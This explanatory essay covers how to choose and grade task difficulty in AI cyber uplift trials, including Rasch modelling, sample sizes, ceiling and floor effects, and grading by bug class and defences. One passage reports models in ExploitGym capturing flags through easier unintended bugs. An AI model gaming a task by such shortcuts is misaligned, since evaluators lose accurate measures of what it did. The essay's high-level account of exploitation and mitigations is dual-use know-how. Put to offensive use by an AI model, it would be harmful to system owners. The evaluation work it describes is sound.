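# Difficulty tiers for vulnerability tasks in AI uplift experiments

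## What an uplift trial measures, and why task difficulty matters

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In cybersecurity, researchers give participants computer systems that contain security flaws, let some of them use an AI model, and compare how far each group gets in breaking in. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about such studies, which increasingly inform decisions about AI. The result depends on the AI, the participants, and how hard the flaws are to find and use. The researchers choose that difficulty. They usually sort tasks into tiers, which are groups of tasks they treat as equally difficult, and a poorly chosen tier can hide a real effect.

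### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that someone could use to get round its security rules. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists many official variants of this definition, and several cover faulty procedures and controls as well as faulty code. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reporting, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as a system's design and as late as its deployment. In uplift experiments, the weakness is typically a programming error, or bug.

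An exploit is the input, script or program that uses a flaw to cause a breach. IEEE, the engineers' association, points out that a flaw leads to harm only if somebody can reach it and is capable of exploiting it.

Finding an unknown bug is a different task from exploiting a publicly known one. The search may cover millions of lines of code, and there may be no bug to find. Someone exploiting a known bug starts with its location, often a published description, and sometimes a working exploit. They still have to make the attack work on a particular machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

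Exploiting a known vulnerability can still be difficult. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes "script kiddies", attackers who run other people's tools, as formerly unable to exploit even known vulnerabilities unless a more skilled programmer had prepared the code. Unknown flaws are mostly used by better-resourced groups. According to Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, these groups discover or buy "zero-days" (flaws that the software's maker has had no chance to fix), whereas AI-generated attacks often target known vulnerabilities, which takes less precision. A "vulnerability task" may therefore require discovery, exploitation or both, and a participant who can do one may be unable to do the other.

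Web injection is one of two types of bug that come up repeatedly in these experiments. It affects sites that build commands from what visitors type. If the site fails to keep a visitor's text separate from its own instructions, part of that text runs as an instruction, and the site may reveal private records from its database. Beginners' courses usually cover the simple forms.

Memory corruption affects programs that manage the computer's memory directly, such as those written in C. A mistake can let such a program write data past the end of the space meant for it and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. An attacker who controls what gets written there can sometimes take over the program, but this usually requires knowledge of how the program lays out its memory, which few beginners have.

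### The parts of a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, describes the most rigorous kind of uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure the difference in what they achieve. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in skill and motivation, so AI access is the most likely explanation for any difference beyond chance. If 30% of the people without AI complete a task and 50% of the people with AI do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines* avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word suggests that the effect must be an improvement, when it can also be negative, for example if the AI wastes people's time.

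The people without AI form the control group, and researchers need to specify what they may use as carefully as what the AI group may use. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues), for instance, compared novices who had AI-generated code with an internet-only baseline. That baseline is sensible because a would-be attacker already has a search engine, so the useful thing to measure is what AI adds to it.

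The contrast is easy to spoil, though. Control participants may secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured effect. People in the AI group may forget that they can still search the web, a problem *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) raises for chemical and biological uplift studies. Their scores then reflect the use of AI instead of search, not in addition to it as the researchers intended.

Some studies compare the same people with and without AI instead of using a separate control group. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), 62 Meta employees attacked one practice machine for an hour with a search engine, then a second machine for an hour with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, Meta's own model. The researchers randomised which machine came first. This controlled for differences in the machines' difficulty but not for practice, because everyone had already spent an hour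 hacking before using the AI. Wan and colleagues list practice as one possible explanation for the differences they saw.

The tasks are usually capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges or similar exercises. A CTF challenge is a deliberately vulnerable system that contains a secret string, the flag, and participants are scored on whether they break in and obtain it. Some challenges contain a single bug, while others require an attack chain, a sequence of steps from first contact with a system to the final goal, in which failure at one step blocks all later ones. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, used three such chains in a trial with 157 participants at the research organisation RAND.

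Researchers also have to choose an outcome to measure. They can count how many people completed the task, or give partial credit by counting the stages each person completed. Wan and colleagues recorded whether each person had scanned the target, identified a way in, got in, and gained full control, and the study lead checked people's own reports against transcripts of their sessions. None of the less experienced participants gained full control in either hour, so their completion count would have been zero both times, but the stage count could still have shown a difference between the hours.

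Finishing times are hard to interpret because only participants who finish have one. If AI helps some weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have run out of time, they will probably finish slowly. The AI group's average time may then rise even though everyone in the group benefited. A study that reports speed without completion rates can therefore conclude that AI slowed people down when it actually helped them.

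### Why novices and experts need separate trials

Two worries motivate this research. AI might create new attackers by helping people with no training continue past the point where they would have given up. Or it might make capable attackers stronger by helping specialists work faster or reach targets that used to be beyond them. Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish between AI broadening the pool of cyber operators and deepening the capabilities of existing ones. A trial with beginners provides evidence about new attackers but poor evidence about what a professional team would gain, and a trial with professionals provides equally poor evidence about beginners.

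Pooling the groups doesn't help, because an average effect near zero may conceal a large gain in one subgroup and a loss in another, as *Principles and Guidelines* notes. Researchers can't easily separate the two afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a study with enough people to detect a moderate overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts. Finding no difference in such a study is very weak evidence that the groups respond alike.

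*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which deals with biological threats, recommends reporting uplift by level of expertise for a different reason. States and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high base, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a group has specialists, proprietary data and advanced equipment. The argument largely applies to hacking too. A professional team that saves a fifth of its time may use that time to do more damage than a beginner who gets twice as far as before but still can't finish an attack.

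Studies draw the lines between novices, technical participants and experts in different places. Strictly, a novice has no relevant training, a technical participant has computing or some security background, and an expert works in offensive security. Wan and colleagues identified experts by their professional experience of authorised attacks, practice in hacking competitions and specialist certificates, and counted everyone else as a novice. But they admitted only people who were familiar with a Linux terminal, the text interface through which much hacking takes place, so their "novices" were technical participants by the stricter definition. Aguirre and colleagues separated novices from technical participants. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a case study of one person's first steps in CTF challenges, describes that person as a "novice-but-skilled IT professional". Someone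 like this may finish in an afternoon a task that an office worker could not do at all, and the word "novice" alone doesn't tell a reader which of the two was tested.

### The same AI on three tasks

An invented example shows how much a trial's result can depend on the choice of task. Suppose researchers recruit twenty beginners and twenty specialists, give half of each group the same AI model, and set everyone three tasks, with a day for each. The first is a practice website with a textbook injection flaw. The second is a small program with a known memory corruption bug that has a published description but no ready-made exploit. The third is an up-to-date web browser, in which participants must find and exploit an unreported memory corruption bug. The table shows how many people succeed.

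| Task | Beginners without AI | Beginners with AI | Specialists without AI | Specialists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice website | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Known memory bug | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown browser bug | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The people and the AI are the same in every row. A researcher who had set only the website task would report that AI helps beginners a great deal and specialists not at all. One who had set only the known memory bug would report that it helps specialists but not beginners. The browser task alone would show no gain for either group, and a hasty reader might conclude that the model is safe to release.

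All three reports would be accurate about what happened, but they could mislead someone who reads them as statements about the AI. The specialists' perfect scores on the website are a ceiling effect, since people who all succeed without AI have no room to improve. The zeros are floor effects, because the task is too hard for everyone, with or without AI. Neither effect shows that the AI didn't help. Some of the beginners with AI may have got halfway through the memory task while those without it never started, and the specialists with AI may have finished the website in half the time, but this trial didn't record partial progress or completion time.

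### Three meanings of "hard"

A task's difficulty depends on who attempts it and what it is compared with, even when the ranking seems obvious, as with the browser task and the website task. A tier label can stand for at least three different properties of a task, so a label that suits one purpose may mislead for another.

One property is how hard the task is for people without AI. Researchers can measure this by the share of participants who complete the task without AI (the unaided solve rate) or by the time skilled people need. Anyone designing an uplift trial needs this number first because it determines how much improvement the trial can show. The number also depends on the population. In the example, the unaided solve rate for the website is 30% among beginners and 100% among specialists, so the website is "easy" only for specialists.

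Researchers separately measure how difficult a task is for an AI working alone. In these AI-alone runs, an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself, attempts the task with little or no human help. The result depends on the model, its tools and the date of the test. It also matters for trials with people, because once an agent can do the whole task, a beginner's success may depend mostly on being able to install the agent and give it the task.

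The RAND challenges show how far these two kinds of difficulty can diverge. According to Sperisen and colleagues, the harder challenges were very difficult both for novices and for technical participants, who had eight hours and the help of chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved all of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a human provided a little oversight to deal with stalled processes. The comparison isn't clean, because the models were newer and also worked as agents, whereas the earlier participants had only chatbots, and either change could account for much of the gap. But the tasks were the same, and the difficulty that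 Aguirre and colleagues' participants had with this tier didn't predict what an agent could do a few months later.

Tasks also differ in how closely they resemble a real attack. *Principles and Guidelines* lists artificial task design among the threats to an experiment's relevance, because researchers often set short, well-defined problems and real work is seldom either. For hacking tasks, the largest omission is probably the defender. In a CTF, nobody is there to notice the intrusion and shut it down. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend adding active defenders, but concede that such tests are far more complex and expensive to build and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

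Realism varies independently of the other kinds of difficulty. Experts can fail to solve a puzzle because its author hid the bug in a way no working programmer would, and solving it would reveal little about the risk to ordinary companies. An unpatched office server with a well-documented flaw might be an easy target by any technical measure, but it would be much closer to what criminals attack.

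## How floors and ceilings hide an effect

A task can hide an effect even when some people solve it and others fail. Suppose 2% of beginners solve a task alone and 4% solve it with AI. The AI has doubled their chances, but in a trial with fifty people per group, that means about one success without AI and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Researchers can calculate how much of a real gain a task will show by using item response theory, the branch of statistics that relates test-takers' ability to the difficulty of exam questions.

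### A model of ability and difficulty

The theory's simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person a single number for ability, θ (theta), and each task a single number for difficulty, b. Both numbers lie on the same scale, and the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. Someone whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Someone one unit above it succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and five units above 99.3%. Below the task's difficulty the figures mirror these: 27%, 12% and 0.7%. Plotted on a graph, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The flat ends are the floor and the ceiling, because there even a large change in ability barely moves the success rate.

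The model becomes simpler if success is expressed in odds instead of percentages. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Under the Rasch model, the logit of a person's probability of success on a task is θ − b, their ability minus the task's difficulty. If AI adds one unit to a person's ability, it adds one to their logit on every task, which multiplies their odds of success by about 2.7. The gain in percentage points depends on their probability of success without AI.

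### Equal help, unequal results

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Novices have an ability of −2 and experts an ability of +2, and AI adds exactly 1 to both. Both groups attempt an easy task (b = −3), a medium one (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 3). The last column gives the number of people a trial would need in each arm, with AI and without, to detect the gain.

| Group | Task difficulty | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | People needed per group |
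|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | −3 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 | 106 |
| Novices | 0 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 | 106 |
| Novices | 3 | 0.67% | 1.80% | 1.1 | about 1,500 |
| Experts | −3 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 0.4 | about 4,000 |
| Experts | 0 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 229 |
| Experts | 3 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 66 |

A researcher who used only the middling task would find that AI raised novices' scores by 15 points and experts' by 7. The AI gave both groups the same help, but the experts had less room to improve. The researcher could wrongly attribute the difference to experts already knowing what the AI would tell them. With only the hard task, the researcher would instead conclude that AI helps experts more. Averaged over all three tasks, the gains are almost identical, at 10.4 points for novices and 10.2 for experts.

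Psychologists have met this problem many times. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study of why people believe statements they have heard before, explains that two influences that add up on one scale may appear to interact on another. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* applies the point to memory tests scored by the proportion of items recalled. If one group gains more than another but the same group scores higher throughout, rescaling can remove the difference in gains, so the paper advises caution even when that difference is statistically significant. Rescaling could also remove the difference in gains between novices and experts on the middling task.

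A ceiling can create an apparent difference as well as hide a real one, by compressing the scores in one condition more than in another. Research on the "attentional blink", people's tendency to miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession, provides an example. Experimenters disagreed for years about whether a harder first target makes the blink worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveyed the experiments and found that in every one that reported such an effect, scores under the different conditions converged near 100%. The experiments without that convergence found no effect.

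### How many people a trial needs

The last column of the table assumes a conventional standard of proof. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (its statistical power), using a two-sided test that would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if AI made no difference. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the usual approximation for the number of people per group is

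n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The bracketed term measures the expected chance variation, and the denominator is the square of the gain. Chance variation is smaller near a floor or a ceiling, which helps, but the squared gain shrinks much faster. This is why the experts need 66 people per group on the hard task and about 4,000 on the easy one. The approximation is rough when successes or failures are very rare, so the two largest figures indicate only scale.

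Few uplift studies come near even the smaller numbers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier experiments with human participants on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with samples that include 8 people in one laboratory trial, 15 teams in another study, 30 experts divided among three conditions, and 57 novices. The three smallest studies found no significant uplift. According to the formula, a trial with 15 people per group would need an AI that adds about two units of ability, twice the gain in the illustration, even with a task of ideal difficulty. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a sample of this size therefore mostly rules out very large effects.

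### The most revealing difficulty

The model can also be used to find the ideal difficulty. Let δ (delta) be the ability that AI adds. A person without AI is at position θ − b on the S-shaped curve, and the same person with AI is at θ − b + δ. The gain a trial can observe is the difference in height between these points.

Imagine making a very hard task gradually easier. Both success rates rise, and the gap between them widens for as long as the rate with AI rises faster. It stops widening when the curve is equally steep at the two points. The steepness at a success rate p is p(1 − p), which is the same for 30% as for 70%, or for 10% as for 90%. The two points must therefore lie at equal distances on either side of 50%, which happens when

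θ − b = −δ/2

The best task has a difficulty that exceeds the unaided participants' ability by half of what the AI adds. For a gain of one unit, the ideal task has an unaided solve rate of about 38%. AI raises that to 62%, and 62 people per group are enough to detect the 24-point difference. For a gain of three units, the ideal unaided solve rate drops to about 18%, and AI raises it to 82%.

Tasks therefore need to be harder when the AI is stronger or the participants are more able. In the illustration, the ideal difficulty is −1.5 for the novices and 2.5 for the experts, so no single task comes close to suiting both.

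Researchers don't have to hit the ideal exactly. With a gain of one unit, any task that between roughly 9% and 79% of people solve unaided will show at least half of the maximum difference. A task that is too easy causes a different problem when the AI is strong. On the task with a 38% unaided solve rate, an AI that adds three units would raise the rate to 92%, and one that adds five units would raise it to 99%. Any sensible trial would show that both systems help, but researchers would have great difficulty showing that one helps much more than the other.

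### Where the model is too simple

It isn't safe to assume that hacking skill is one quantity, as in the Rasch model, or that AI adds the same amount of it to everyone, as in the illustration.

Skill at working with AI may be separate from skill at the task. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) fitted an item response model to data from 667 people who answered questions with and without AI, and found that the ability to solve problems alone was distinct from the ability to solve them with AI. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI but no better alone. On average, GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. If hacking is similar, two novices with the same unaided ability could gain quite different amounts from AI, and grouping trial participants only by security background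 would not explain why.

The gain also depends on what the AI could do without the person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 studies, found that the improvement over people working alone varied with whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In an extreme case, everyone in a cyber trial hands the middling task to an AI agent that solves it 90% of the time. The novices go from 12% to 90%, equivalent to more than four units of ability, while the experts go from 88% to 90%, or about a fifth of a unit. The novices really do gain more here, so the unequal percentages aren't an artefact of the scale.

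Comparison with unaided people also makes little sense for some tasks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that comparing "human only" with "human and AI" leaves out tasks that neither the human nor the AI could attempt alone. The Rasch model assigns every such task a small unaided success rate, but if the true rate is zero, the odds ratio is undefined and there is no unaided ability for the AI to add to.

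A task that everybody fails or everybody passes can't reveal a gain, whatever the true pattern of gains is. The model's exact percentages are less reliable than its general finding that a task best shows the difference between two groups when one group's success rate is below 50% and the other's is above it.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Researchers report uplift in at least three ways: the difference in success rates in percentage points, the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it), and the odds ratio (the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it). Near a floor or a ceiling, these measures can rank the same results differently.

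For the novices in the illustration, AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points on the easy task and 1.1 points on the hard one, so it seems to help far more on the easy task. It seems to help more on the hard task if we use the risk ratio, because success becomes 2.7 times as likely on that task and 1.2 times as likely on the easy one. The example was built so that the odds ratio is 2.7 for both tasks.

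The best measure depends on the purpose. Someone estimating how many additional attackers could succeed needs percentage points: if a thousand novices tried the hard task, AI would produce about eleven more successes. The ratio of 2.7 sounds alarming but doesn't show how rare those successes are. The risk ratio is almost useless near the ceiling, because experts who already succeed 99.33% of the time can't become even 1% more likely to succeed, even though their failures fall by more than 60%. The odds ratio is the fairest measure for comparing tiers if the model is roughly right, but readers easily mistake it for a risk ratio, and it is much larger than the risk ratio when the outcome is common. Readers can work out all three measures if a study reports both groups' raw success rates.

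### Why solve times mislead

At the ceiling, where all the experts finish, a trial can still measure whether those with AI finish sooner. When many people fail, though, average finishing times can be badly misleading because of the problem noted earlier, as a small example shows.

Suppose two groups of ten people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Without AI, only the two strongest finish, after two and three hours. With AI, their counterparts each take half an hour less, and four weaker people also finish, two after six hours and two after seven. The average time among those who finish is 2.5 hours without AI and 5 hours with it, so AI appears to double the time even though nobody became slower.

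Random assignment makes the full groups comparable but not the finishers, because AI affects who finishes. The remedy is to include everyone in the average. If each person who fails counts as having used the full eight hours, the averages become 6.9 hours without AI and 6.2 with it, so the difference is at least in the right direction. Statisticians call this a restricted mean. They often show it alongside a Kaplan–Meier curve, which plots the share of all participants who have finished by each moment.

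### A laboratory task that unaided volunteers could finish

Three experiments outside hacking show these problems in practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the harmless protein from which the body makes insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, each day's stage depended on the one before, and anyone who failed could try again.

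On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI and three of the five with AI completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. Chemical tests then confirmed proinsulin in samples from two people without AI and three with it. The researchers concluded that their protocol had low "resolving power", because volunteers without AI could mostly complete it.

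Allowing a second attempt raised the unaided completion rate from 20% to 60% and cut the difference between the groups from two people to one. Experts also gave brief guidance to participants who got stuck, which presumably helped the people without AI at least as much. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that their result isn't a clean measure of the protocol's difficulty. Any rule about retries or hints changes the tier, even if the task itself stays the same.

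With five people per group, the trial had no real prospect of a significant result anyway. Because three of the five people without AI succeeded, even a perfect score from the AI group would have given a two-sided p-value of 0.44, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The paper reporting the trial argues against judging such studies by significance tests.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a protocol that very few people, or none, can complete without AI. That avoids the ceiling, but the calculation above suggests it is good advice only when the AI being tested is very strong. For an AI that adds one unit of ability, a task that almost nobody can solve unaided is about as uninformative as one that everybody completes.

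### A large trial that ended near the floor

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a far larger and more careful study, had the opposite problem. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading language models of summer 2025. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

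Only 5.2% of the people with AI managed this (4 of 77), compared with 6.6% of those without (5 of 76). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier, with 18.8% of people completing the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. In logits, both pairs of figures imply that AI would add about one unit of ability, the same as in the illustration. But only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, and from that starting point one unit would raise the success rate only to about 16%. By the formula given earlier, detecting that increase would take about 170 people per group, more than twice as many as the trial had.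 Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few unaided successes, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Requiring all three tasks made the problem worse. The planners assumed that between 42% and 58.5% of people would complete each core task without AI, which is close to ideal for a single task, but this meant that only 18.8% were expected to complete all three. In the trial, the unaided group's completion rate for cell growing was close to the planners' assumption, but only about 18% completed the DNA assembly and 12% the virus production. In a cyber trial, steps of moderate difficulty can likewise add up to an attack chain that hardly anyone finishes.

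The results for individual tasks partly follow the model's pattern. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The table shows three of those, for which the published results give nearly the same odds ratio. The fourth was a preliminary exercise in using a pipette accurately. About 78% of people passed it without AI and 82% with it, an odds ratio of only 1.3.

| Task in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Odds ratio | One-sided p-value |
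|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.059 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 | 1.7 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.290 |

Percentage points or p-values alone would suggest that AI probably helped with growing cells and did little for the other two tasks. The odds suggest that AI helped by a similar amount on all three, but that the effect was harder to detect on the harder tasks. This is unproven, because each of the three results is also compatible with no effect. The AI group also did slightly worse on DNA assembly, and the tasks weren't independent, since participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could produce the virus.

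Partial progress showed the effect more clearly than completion did. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 recorded steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance further. On the harder tasks, fewer than half of the participants in either group finished, so there was no median finishing time. The analysis of speed included everyone, whether or not they finished. For growing cells, the restricted mean time was six days shorter with AI (95% confidence interval, 1 to 11 days).

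These analyses deserve less weight than the main outcome, because the researchers chose the step-by-step model after seeing how few people had finished, and because reaching a later step isn't the same as being able to make a virus. The trial as a whole shows that any help AI gave novices was too small to get many of them through a sequence this hard in eight weeks, but it doesn't support the claim that AI gave them no help.

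### A writing task at the ceiling

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so it wasn't an uplift trial in the strict sense. In training, one group learned to treat the AI as a "thought partner" and the other learned the program's ordinary features. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about the company's use of AI, and another AI model graded it out of 20.

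Of the documents submitted, 68% received full marks. The average score was 18.1 with the partner training and 17.3 without it, and the planned comparison of scores found no significant difference (p = 0.223). The researchers then compared how many of the same documents received full marks. The share was 77.0% with the training and 61.8% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.022). This difference can be reported as 15 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.25 or an odds ratio of 2.07, and the odds ratio makes the effect sound much larger than the risk ratio does.

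The ceiling explains how both results could be true. When two thirds of the scores are identical, the average depends heavily on the minority of poor documents, and a shift from good to perfect hardly changes it. But Farach and colleagues chose the perfect-score test only after seeing the scores pile up at the top, as they acknowledge. Choosing a test after looking at the data gives researchers more chances to find an effect, so the p-value for perfect scores is weaker evidence than it appears. The result also weakens at lower cutoffs, becoming barely significant for scores of 18 or more (p = 0.049) and not significant for 17 or more (p = 0.131).

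The AI grader caused part of the ceiling effect. Human raters who marked a sample of documents from the same task gave an average score of 11.8, compared with the AI grader's 17.3, and used more of the scale. The documents were weaker and more varied than the AI grader's scores indicated, and a stricter marking scheme might have separated them without any change to the task.

Comparing only the people who finished causes a more serious problem. In the group with the partner training, 55% of people never submitted a document, compared with 37% in the other group. If the people who dropped out would have written weaker responses, the trained group's remaining documents would look better even if the training did nothing. The researchers calculated that, because of this, the true effect on perfect scores could be anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 31-point gain. A simpler check is to count everyone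 assigned to each group and treat a missing document as less than a perfect score. On that count, 67 of 194 people (35%) got a perfect score with the partner training and 76 of 194 (39%) did without it, so the apparent benefit reverses.

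## Grading by bug class, target and defences

Researchers need a task's unaided solve rate to place it near its ideal difficulty, but they don't have that rate until people have attempted the task. Before recruiting anyone, they can sort tasks into tiers by the kind of bug, the program that contains it, and the program's defences.

### Injection and memory corruption

The usual order puts web injection in an easy tier and memory corruption in a hard one, partly because memory corruption requires the solver to know much more. For a simple injection, the solver only has to understand roughly how a website builds a database command and write a fragment of one in a fairly readable language. For memory corruption, according to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the solver has to work out how a running program arranges its memory, follow individual processor instructions, and craft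 inputs that satisfy tight constraints.

The feedback a solver gets also differs. A website responds to each attempt almost at once, and an error message or a changed page often shows that the solver is getting closer. A corrupted program usually crashes, and the solver needs a debugger, a tool for inspecting programs as they run, to find out why. Some bugs don't even cause a crash. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) found this with bugs in the part of a browser that translates JavaScript into machine code. The translation is wrong, but the program may still access only the memory it should, in which case the standard detectors miss the error.

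An injection that works once will usually work again, because the site treats the same text in the same way. A memory exploit may depend on where the program put its data or on the timing of two events, so it can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The difficulty of a memory task therefore depends partly on the scoring rule. Lee and Brumley give credit only if an exploit works in all three of their test rounds, each with a different memory layout, whereas an ordinary CTF challenge can be solved with one lucky success.

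Beginners can find free public lessons on both classes. *Smashing the stack for fun and profit*, a well-known introduction to memory corruption, dates from 1996. The teaching material differs more at the advanced level, where most of what is published on browsers and operating systems is for specialists.

Lee and Brumley call web exploitation "essentially a single-step outcome", since the attacker either reads the database or doesn't. That is reasonable if someone has already pointed out the flaw, but it understates the work when a solver must find the vulnerable field among hundreds, or log in as a particular kind of user before the flaw appears.

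The usual order can therefore reverse. A memory overflow in the only input of a fifty-line program, with published source code and no defences, is a standard first exercise that a patient beginner with a tutorial may finish in an afternoon. But a specialist could spend days on a large business application and miss an injection bug if the application stores a visitor's text safely on one page, then inserts it into a database command a month later, when a manager runs a report. The visitor sees no error or change.

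### The program around the bug

Code size matters less if the task description names the faulty function, although the solver still has to understand how that function interacts with the rest of the program.

Set-up can take up much of a short trial. Each ExploitBench test environment occupies about 80 gigabytes and includes debugging tools and several ready-made versions of the browser engine. A novice who had to assemble all this might never reach the bug, and the trial would mostly measure skill at installing software. Without source code, the solver also needs the specialist skill of reconstructing the program's logic from machine code.

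Wang and colleagues consider the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, an especially hard target, partly because some bugs appear only when the program is in a particular state. Other processes constantly rearrange the memory that an attacker needs to predict, many kernel bugs depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a small change in configuration may require a different approach. A crash also leaves little information behind.

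Hints can move a task to a different tier. Wang and colleagues give the solver an input that triggers the bug but normally withhold the patch, the code change that fixed it. Lee and Brumley provide the patch and withhold the input. Finding the faulty lines is then mostly a matter of reading the patch, and each of the nine AI models in their study reached those lines on at least 38 of 41 bugs. Many of the patches also came with a test that already triggered the bug.

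The length of an attack chain also affects its difficulty. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time, with one try per step, will finish a 32-step chain 52% of the time. At 90% per step, they will finish it 3% of the time. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, includes a 32-step chain through a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Working alone, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished the chain in one of ten attempts.

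The surrounding program may also contain an easier bug than the intended one. In ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended bug for only 157 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 and used the intended bug for 120. In most of the other cases, the model found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it was given. A difficulty grade based on the intended bug is too high for such a task, and participants in a human trial could find the same shortcut.

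### What defences prevent

Most modern software includes mitigations, built-in defences that make a bug harder to exploit without removing it. The table lists the common ones, along with two defences for websites.

| Defence | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | The processor running an attacker's data as if it were code |
| Address randomisation | Predicting where code and data will be in memory |
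| Stack canary | Overwriting a function's return address unnoticed, because a secret value next to it changes too |
| Control-flow integrity | Redirecting the program to a place its authors never meant it to jump to |
| Sandbox | Using control of one component to reach the rest of the system |
| Input filtering (web) | Text that looks like a command reaching the database |
| Parameterised query (web) | The database treating a visitor's text as part of a command |

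A filter is a mitigation that makes an injection task harder, but the unsafe command is still there and unusual text may get past. A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text separately, which removes the injection bug wherever programmers use it properly. A task with parameterised queries throughout therefore has no ordinary injection bug to exploit.

Mitigations tend to multiply difficulty because an attacker has to get past all of them in the same attempt. Suppose 40% of specialists can exploit an unprotected bug. One mitigation stops half of those who would otherwise succeed, and another stops four out of five. If the two work independently, the success rate with both is 40% × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4%. Their separate effects can't be added, because losses of 20 and 32 percentage points would total 52, more than the original 40. A group that started at 10% would end up at 1%,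 so two ordinary settings can turn a task of useful difficulty into one that almost nobody completes.

In the Rasch model, this multiplication becomes addition again. When success is already rare, a mitigation that stops four out of five attackers who would otherwise succeed adds about 1.6 units to the task's difficulty.

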